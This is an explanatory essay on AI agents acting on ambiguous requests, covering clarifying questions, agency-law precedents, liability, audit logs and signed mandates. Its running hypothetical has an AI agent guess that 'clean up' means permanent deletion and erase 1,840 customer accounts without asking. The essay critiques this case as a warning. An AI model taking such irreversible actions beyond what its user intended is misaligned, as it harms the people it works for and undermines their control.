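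People pay more attention to some requests than others. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with about 3% of permission prompts. Plans contain more to object to, but users probably also read them more carefully. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected code changes line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands, perhaps because they had something concrete to check. An operator could therefore replace ten prompts about single steps with one question about the plan, and save separate prompts for actions the agent can't undo.

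Where possible, a question should require a real choice. The manager can answer "Allow?" by habit, but not "Archive, delete or correct?" This is a reasonable guess but untested, because the fatigue figures are for permission prompts, not clarifying questions.

When the agent asks also matters. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) cites research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work. In the ticket case, adding even 10 minutes of recovery to the 3-minute question brings the total to 13 minutes, which is worse than the 9.2 minutes for archiving without asking. In that case, the agent should archive the accounts and hold its question about deletion until the manager takes a break. Bui and Evangelopoulos argue that an agent should treat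 silence as one of its options and learn from how each user responds. They found no deployed coding agent whose public documentation describes a real calculation of how disruptive an interruption would be.

### Wrong answers and changed minds

Users don't always know the answer. The manager can say what the clean-up is for, but may not know whether the law allows the company to delete the records. If the only choices are "yes" and "no", the manager might guess. The agent should also offer "I don't know" and suggest who might know, such as the company's lawyers.

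Someone who has the right information can still give a wrong answer. In SWE-Clar, a second model checked the simulated client's replies before the agent saw them. The client had the complete requirements, yet it got at least 7% of its first drafts wrong. Nobody checks the reply of a real manager answering from memory, so the agent should compare it with the evidence. If the manager chooses "delete" and the agent has found a policy that requires the company to keep records for seven years, the agent should mention the policy before deleting.

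A correct answer can also go out of date. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces IntentFlux, a benchmark in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements over a conversation. Eight models each attempted the same 125 tasks in two forms. They fully solved 58% to 64% of the tasks when the final request came in a single message, but only 18% to 26% when they had to work it out from a conversation with many changes.

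Conversation length accounts for little of this. In a separate comparison, the average score was 0.78 for a single message, 0.73 for an equally long conversation with no changes, and 0.47 when the user kept changing requirements. The hardest version is a stress test, with up to five discarded values for each requirement. In SWE-chat, only about 5% to 8% of sessions had a user who mainly changed goals along the way.

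Summarising the conversation didn't reliably help, since a summary can preserve both the old requirement and the new one. Zhang and colleagues did better with a separate tracker that keeps a list of current requirements and removes anything that depended on a discarded one. The tracker raised the average score from 0.37 to 0.47. A perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.55, well below the single-message score, so the old messages apparently still misled the model.

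Another reason to ask early is that a late answer often replaces an assumption the agent has already built on, which leaves it in much the same position as when a user changes their mind. Suppose the manager first chooses "delete" and an hour later writes, "Actually, archive them." The agent has to drop both the deletion and the email it had drafted telling customers their data was gone. Before any step it can't undo, the agent should show the manager the current list of decisions. Aporia keeps a list like this that users can edit, and 13 of the 14 programmers found it useful.

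### When nobody replies

The simulated users in these experiments always reply, so there is little evidence on what an agent should do when a real one doesn't. The costs worked out earlier still point to a sensible policy. The agent should put a deadline in the question and say what it will do if it hears nothing:

> If I don't hear from you by noon on Thursday, I'll archive 1,780 accounts, which I can restore, and prepare corrected phone numbers without applying them. I won't delete anything.

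The default must be something the agent can undo. Here it also does part of what a second interpretation would require, because the corrections will be ready if the manager wants them. To set the deadline, the agent should work backwards from Friday, allowing time for its own work and for the manager to object. A question sent on Monday leaves much more time for both than one sent on Thursday morning.

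While the agent waits, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can send one reminder or contact a colleague whom the operator has authorised to decide, but hourly reminders would teach the manager to ignore them.

Silence never counts as permission for something the agent can't undo, even if waiting means missing Friday's deadline.

The reply may still come after the deadline. Suppose the manager writes "delete them" the following Monday, after twelve of the customers have placed new orders. The manager was answering a question about accounts with no orders in two years, which no longer describes those twelve. The agent should run the search again, take those accounts off the list and show the manager the new total before deleting anything.

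## Recording the decision and assigning responsibility for errors

Suppose an agent permanently deletes the manager's 1,840 customer accounts when the manager only wanted the phone numbers corrected. Rebuilding the records takes 2,000 minutes whether a rewriting layer, the main model or the manager chose "delete". But who made that choice affects who could have foreseen the mistake, who could have prevented it and who can prove what went wrong.

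Three parties might share the blame: the manager, the operator (here an outside company that sells the agent to the manager's employer) and the developer that trained the main model.

| How "delete" came about | Manager | Operator | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden rewrite | Wrote a vague sentence but never saw the order to delete | Installed the rewriting layer and could have audited it | Supplied a model that carried out a clear order |
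| Model's guess | Wrote the sentence and was available to answer a question | Provided a deletion tool with no undo and no rule about asking | Trained the model and could measure how often it guesses |
| Approved question | Chose "delete" | Designed the question and decided what the manager would see | Had little part in it, unless the model wrote a misleading question |

The operator is mostly responsible for the hidden rewrite. A manager can foresee that a colleague might misread "clean up", but not that software will replace it with an order to delete. The operator could have caught the change in an audit and may hold the only proof of it, since the main model's log contains only the order to delete. The developer takes on some of the responsibility if it runs the rewriter, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 3.

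A guess by the model is harder to assess. If the agent had found the ticket in which customers asked for deletion, it had good reason to think that the manager meant "delete". Deleting without asking was still a mistake, because the expected loss was 200 minutes and a question would have taken 3. The operator could have foreseen the problem, since published tests show that models often guess, and could have prevented the loss with a recycle bin or a rule that the agent ask before deleting. The developer would deserve more of the blame if it had told operators that its model always asks first.

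When a person approved the action, responsibility for an error depends heavily on how the question was worded. A manager who read "delete 1,840 accounts permanently" and chose it over archiving made the decision. But a manager who clicked "Allow" on the fiftieth prompt of the day barely made a decision, and the operator had good reason to expect that.

All three versions involve a misunderstood request. If the agent understood the request but carried it out badly, as probably happened with the professor's lecture notes, nobody's interpretation caused the loss.

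### Human agents with unclear orders

Courts have long dealt with this problem, because merchants used to send short orders by letter and telegram to agents on other continents. The leading English case is *Ireland v. Livingston* (House of Lords, 1872). A merchant ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius and allowed them 50 tons more or less if that helped them find a suitable ship. The agents could get only about 390 tons at his price. They shipped that, and he refused it. The Lords ruled for the agents because theirs was a reasonable reading of his letter.

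Under this rule, if a principal (the person an agent acts for) gives an order with two possible meanings, and the agent fairly and honestly chooses one, the principal can't reject what the agent did by saying he meant the other.

In *Majeed v. Weiss et al*, a case from Ceylon, Bertram C.J. (1921) extended the rule to an order that left something out. A London merchant telegraphed his agent in India, Gordon Bonas, "Oil holidays. You cable Alim renew." The merchant wanted the seller to renew an expired offer of 150 tons of coconut oil so that he could look for a buyer. Bonas thought he was supposed to accept the renewed offer, and did. Bertram accepted that the telegram wasn't strictly ambiguous, but reasoned that telegrams are short and "leave something to be supplied". The agent's addition was reasonable, so the contract bound the merchant.

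Bonas did ask what the telegram meant, but he asked the seller. The seller correctly told him that it seemed to request a renewal, but that didn't settle whether Bonas could accept. An AI agent could make the same mistake by looking for an answer in a document written by someone with a different interest, such as the customers' ticket.

The English Court of Appeal set out a limit to the rule in *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), a dispute over a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents. Lord Justice Robert Goff said that if the ambiguity is obvious on the face of the document, it may well be right for the agent to get its instructions clarified if there is time, especially if the agent has modern means of communication.

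The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Credit Agricole Indosuez v Banque Nationale de Paris* (2001) shows how much that limit can matter. One bank had asked another to confirm a letter of credit whose terms mixed two types of credit. The confirming bank could pay the seller early and claim the money back under the first type, but would do so at its own risk under the second. It paid US$1.33 million on the day it passed on the terms, and the seller turned out to be part of a fraud. The court held that the credit was of the second type. It added that even if the confirming bank had been acting as an agent when it paid, the ambiguity was so obvious that any reasonable banker would have asked for clarification. The bank had shown "undue haste" and had to bear the loss.

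In the European Asian Bank case, by contrast, the paying bank first told the other bank what it wanted to do and paid only after a reply that raised no objection, which is close to stating an assumption before acting on it. In *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), the agents' terms could reasonably mean that contracts they made would stand unless the principals objected. The High Court of Australia held that a jury could treat the principals' failure to object within a reasonable time as consent.

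US law reaches a similar result based on what the agent had authority to do. Under section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US case law, an agent has authority to do what the principal's words designate or imply, and acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. Both depend on what the agent reasonably understands when it decides how to act. In an example from Open Casebook, a collection of free legal textbooks, someone who asks a mechanic to repair the brakes doesn't have to authorise each turn of the socket wrench, but the request doesn't authorise the mechanic to open a laboratory for new braking technology.

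A human assistant who deleted the manager's accounts could argue that "clean up" can mean "delete". The argument would probably fail if the manager was at the next desk on Monday, because the ambiguity was obvious and there was time to ask. It would be stronger if the manager was on a plane until Friday, though the assistant could still have archived the accounts instead. It would fail if the assistant knew about the new billing system, since deleting the accounts doesn't fix their phone numbers. Similarly, an operator that gives its agent access to more of the company's files gives people reason to expect better guesses from the agent.

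None of these judgments depended on whether anyone could undo the act. A court could consider reversibility when deciding what was reasonable, but an operator shouldn't assume that an interpretation good enough for a coconut oil contract is also good enough for a permanent deletion.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

An AI system isn't a legal person. Nobody can sue it, it has no money to pay damages, and it can't owe the manager loyalty or care. The official commentary to the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The rule in *Ireland v. Livingston* therefore can't protect the software, which has no liability to be protected from. It is an open question whether the operator can rely on the rule by arguing that its system chose a reasonable reading and that the manager must accept it.

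The banking cases best support that argument. Banks carry out their customers' instructions, largely by machine, and owe them duties while doing so. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court said that a bank has to use reasonable skill and care only where an instruction's validity or content is unclear or leaves the bank a choice about how to carry it out, as quoted in Guildhall Chambers' *Philipp v Barclays Bank plc [2023] UKSC 25* (2023). Hausfeld's *The Supreme Court determines the Quincecare duty’s capacity* describes the general duty as one to interpret and ascertain the customer's instructions as well as act on them. If courts treated an operator like a bank, the operator would have some freedom to interpret instructions but would have to ask about obvious gaps.

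A rewriting layer fits badly into this scheme because it turns the manager's unclear sentence into a clear one before it reaches the main model. An operator could then argue that the main model received a definite order and had nothing to ask about. That argument ought to fail, because the operator's own software removed the ambiguity. An old banking case, *Equitable Trust v. Dawson*, supports the same conclusion. Buyers told their bank to pay a seller in Batavia (now Jakarta) only against a quality certificate from "experts". The instruction travelled by cable in a code that used the same word for singular and plural. The bank paid on a certificate from one expert, and the seller had committed fraud.

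In *Equitable Trust Company of New York v. Dawson Partners, Ltd* (1926), the King's Bench judge ruled for the bank, and the report describes the cable route as one the buyers had selected. The buyers eventually won in the House of Lords (1927), where the report describes the intermediary as one the buyers had nominated and the bank had adopted. The manager neither chose the rewriting layer nor knew about it, and so has a better case than those buyers.

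Good faith is also difficult to assess. According to Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*, an agent has authority if it "reasonably believes" that the principal wants it to act. Even if a language model has something like beliefs, a court would have to decide whether they count and, if not, whose beliefs do. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where trading software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. That worked because the program always followed its rules. With a language model, nobody at the operator or the developer wrote a rule that "clean up" means "delete", so examining their state of mind would reveal little.

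A court could instead ask whether a careful operator would have released a system that made this choice with this tool. That seems more sensible because it depends on testing and safeguards, which leave evidence, rather than on what a model sincerely thought.

If the manager's employer runs the agent itself, no separate company is in the bank's position. The employer has misused its own tool and bears the loss unless its contract with the developer or another supplier says otherwise. Contracts also matter if a separate company runs the agent, because software terms often limit what a supplier has to pay.

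Such terms may not be safe to rely on. In *Swotbooks.com Ltd v Royal Bank of Scotland Plc* (High Court, 2011), an online bookseller had signed a form that let its bank pay whatever a supplier claimed under a letter of credit. The bank paid £231,021 against documents that didn't meet the letter's conditions. When the bookseller challenged the form as unreasonable, the bank stopped relying on it and lost the case. The judge did not decide whether the form was valid. An operator whose terms authorise "any action the agent takes" could face a similar challenge.

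### Rules that already apply to software

The best-known ruling on a company's AI system is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. It replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, but a page linked from the same reply said they couldn't apply after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

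The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

An operator is therefore unlikely to avoid liability by blaming its software as if it were a separate party. But *Moffatt* was about a false statement to a customer, not an agent acting on a customer's unclear request. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as a small step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to a legal discussion group, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis of the problem.

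US rules on electronic contracts are older and more specific. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted since 1999, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, such programs can form binding contracts even if nobody looked at the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also accepts contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

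If someone makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent, the state act also lets them cancel the result if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what they received, and not have benefited from it. The typical case is a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a site with no confirmation page.

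The official commentary also discusses a buyer who orders 100 widgets and whose own computer system, acting as a rewriting layer, changes the number to 1,000. The act lets the buyer cancel if the two sides had agreed on a procedure for detecting such changes, the buyer followed it, the seller didn't, and following it would have revealed the change. Otherwise, the ordinary law of mistake applies. Neither rule helps the manager, because deleting records from the company's own database isn't a transaction with anyone else. The rules do give operators of shopping agents a strong reason to show a confirmation page.

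The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and a manufacturer must pay for damage caused by a defect even if the manufacturer wasn't negligent. Only individuals can claim, and the directive covers destroyed data only if they didn't use it for professional purposes, so the manager's employer couldn't use it to recover the cost of rebuilding a customer database. Someone whose agent deleted their family photos while "cleaning up" could try to claim. They would have to persuade a court that an agent that guesses in such a case is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and no court has yet had the chance to rule on that under the directive.

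Several developments in 2025 and 2026 concern AI agents without settling the point:

- California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue about foreseeability and about other people's share of the fault.
- In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants argue that a company selling screening software acted as an agent of the employers who used it. A federal judge let that argument proceed in 2024 and allowed a group claim in 2025. The alleged agent is the company, not its software.
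- *Amazon v. Perplexity* is about whether a shopping agent can use Amazon's site with the shopper's permission but not Amazon's. A federal judge sided with Amazon at a preliminary stage in March 2026. What the shopper meant wasn't in dispute.
- In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI.

None of them decides who pays when an agent misreads an ambiguous instruction from its own user. Until a court or legislature does, the answer will depend on general contract and negligence law, and on what each side can prove.

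### What to put in the record

In *Moffatt*, evidence mattered as much as legal principle. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, while Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked. The airline's defence based on its contract terms failed because it didn't supply a copy of them. It also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, and the tribunal inferred that this evidence wouldn't have helped the airline.

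An operator that wants to know what its agent did, or to defend it, should keep the following for every action that changes something.

| Entry | What to store | Dispute it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Original words | The user's exact message, with the sender and time | Did the manager ever write "delete"? |
| Rewrites | Each new version, the component that wrote it, and the version of that component's instructions | Where did "permanently" come from? |
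| Readings considered | The readings, the evidence for each, and the files the agent had opened by then | Was the choice reasonable, given what the agent knew? |
| Who decided | The user, the main model, the rewriter or an operator default | Did anyone ask the manager? |
| Question and answer | The full text and options as displayed, the reply, and both times | What did the manager approve? |
| Final action | The tool call, the list of accounts, the result and any way to undo it | Did the agent do what was decided? |

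The "who decided" entry takes one word, but ordinary logs often lack it. Without it, an investigator has to work out from thousands of lines whether "delete" came from a person. The entry also lets the operator count how many deletions in the past month were based on a guess.

The software that receives the message should store the original words before the preprocessor handles them. If the preprocessor were responsible for saving them, it might save its own version instead.

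Under the Restatement, the relevant understanding is the one the agent has when it decides how to act, so the agent should write down the possible readings before it chooses one. An explanation given afterwards is weak evidence, like an agent's apology, and even a list written in advance may not reflect the actual reasons for the choice. The record of files and search results should therefore come from the tools' own logs. If those logs show that the agent never opened the announcement about the new billing system, the manager and the operator can at least agree on what it missed.

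An agent that can delete accounts shouldn't be able to edit its own record. The operator can store the record where the agent can only add to it, and give the user a copy. If former customers asked the company to erase their data, the record should hold account numbers instead of names and addresses, and the operator should set a date for removing those numbers too.

Recording should continue after the action, because what people do next can change who is responsible. A principal who accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act may *ratify* it, or approve it after the fact. In *Majeed v. Weiss*, the London merchant objected to the oil contract but later took delivery of 48 tons and accounted for them at the contract price. Bertram held that the merchant had ratified the contract, regardless of what the telegram meant.

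The bookseller in the Swotbooks case avoided ratifying its bank's payment because of a note in its accounts. Its balance sheet treated the payment as reducing its debt to the supplier, and the judge said that this alone would have amounted to ratification. But the same balance sheet listed a claim of £231,000 against the bank, with a note that the directors had refused permission for the payment, and this was enough to defeat the bank's argument. A manager who discovers the deletion should likewise object in writing at once, and the operator's record should have a place for the objection.

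A company takes a risk if it avoids keeping records because they could be used against it. It could face an inference like the one in *Moffatt*. Under the new EU directive, courts can also order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to do so. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption, but that is difficult without a record.

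### What a signature proves

Payments are where companies have gone furthest in recording what a user authorised. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules for agents that buy things. It relies on *mandates*, which are cryptographically signed digital documents. Anyone with the matching public key can check which key signed a mandate and whether it has changed since.

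The first version has three kinds:

- A *cart mandate* lists exact items and prices. The merchant signs the cart, and a user who is present then approves it.
- An *intent mandate* is for purchases the agent makes while the user is away. It sets conditions, such as which merchants the agent can use and when the permission expires.
- A *payment mandate* tells the bank or card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

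Suppose a user asks an agent to "buy two tickets as soon as they go on sale, up to $300" and signs an intent mandate with those words. The agent buys two tickets at $280 each. The user meant $300 in total and objects to the $560 charge. The signature is valid and the mandate is unaltered, which shows that the user approved the wording but not whether the limit was per ticket or in total.

A separate field for the total price would remove that ambiguity, but someone would have to fill it in. In the first version of the protocol, the shopping agent writes the plain-language description of what the user wants, and the user confirms it. The agent therefore acts as a rewriting layer, with the advantage that the user can see its version before signing. If the agent writes "no more than $300 per ticket", an attentive user will correct it, but a hurried user will sign it, and the record will contain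 a clear limit that the user never intended.

The signature reveals any rewrite made after signing, but not one made before. It can't prove that the user read the text, understood it or saw other options. It may not prove that the screen displayed what the user signed, because the operator's software controls both the display and the signing.

A cart mandate would have worked better here, since a total of $560 is hard to misread. For the manager's request, the equivalent is a signed list of the 1,840 accounts with the words "delete permanently". If the deletion tool accepts only the accounts on that list, the signed list prevents some errors as well as proving what the manager approved. An investigator would need the original message and the question that led to the approval to find out whether the manager had wanted something else, so the mandate should include or link to both.

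### When asking shifts the blame

This record-keeping could make things worse for the manager. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people blame the nearest human when an automated system fails, even if that person barely controlled it. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

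One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light in the control room went off when the system sent a valve the signal to close. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed, but it was stuck open and the reactor was losing coolant. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, although the panel had no direct indicator of the valve's position.

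If an agent asks "Proceed with the clean-up?", the manager may think they are agreeing to tidy some records, but the log will show an approval just before 1,840 deletions. An operator worried about lawsuits might add more of these prompts because they produce evidence in its favour, even though approval fatigue makes them a weak safeguard. Better record-keeping makes this problem worse if it preserves the approval but leaves out the context needed to explain it.

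The law can be hard on someone who has approved a clear instruction. Fraudsters tricked Fiona Philipp into sending £700,000 abroad, and she confirmed the payments herself. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that her bank had no general duty to refuse a payment, even if it believed the customer had been deceived. A manager who clicked "delete" could face a similar argument, even if the question was misleading.

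This is a good objection to prompts whose main purpose is to collect approvals. It is a weaker objection to asking in general, because the alternatives can leave the user with even less control. In the hidden rewrite, the manager had no say and still lost the accounts.

Answering the agent's question should make a person responsible only for what they could understand and control. The manager should be responsible for choosing "delete" if the question included the number of accounts, stated that deletion was permanent and listed the other readings, and if the manager had time to think. If the question didn't mention the sixty customers who owed money, the manager shouldn't be responsible for losing those debts, because the agent had that information and the manager might not have. If the only choices were "Allow" and missing Friday's deadline, the operator should keep most of the responsibility.

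With each answer, an operator can record the whole screen the manager saw, how many prompts they had already seen that day and how long they took to respond. An approval given two seconds after a long question appeared is weak evidence that the manager made a considered decision. It doesn't prove carelessness, since some people know at once what they want. An employer could also misuse the timings to monitor staff, so access to them should be limited to investigating errors.

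Lawmakers can also move the loss back to the company better placed to prevent it. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud up to £85,000 for domestic transfers, even though the customers approved the payments. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives both a reason to stop suspicious transfers. Customers can still lose the protection if they are grossly negligent. No comparable scheme covers AI agents, but an operator could agree in its contract to pay for restoring anything its agent deletes without first showing the user a list.
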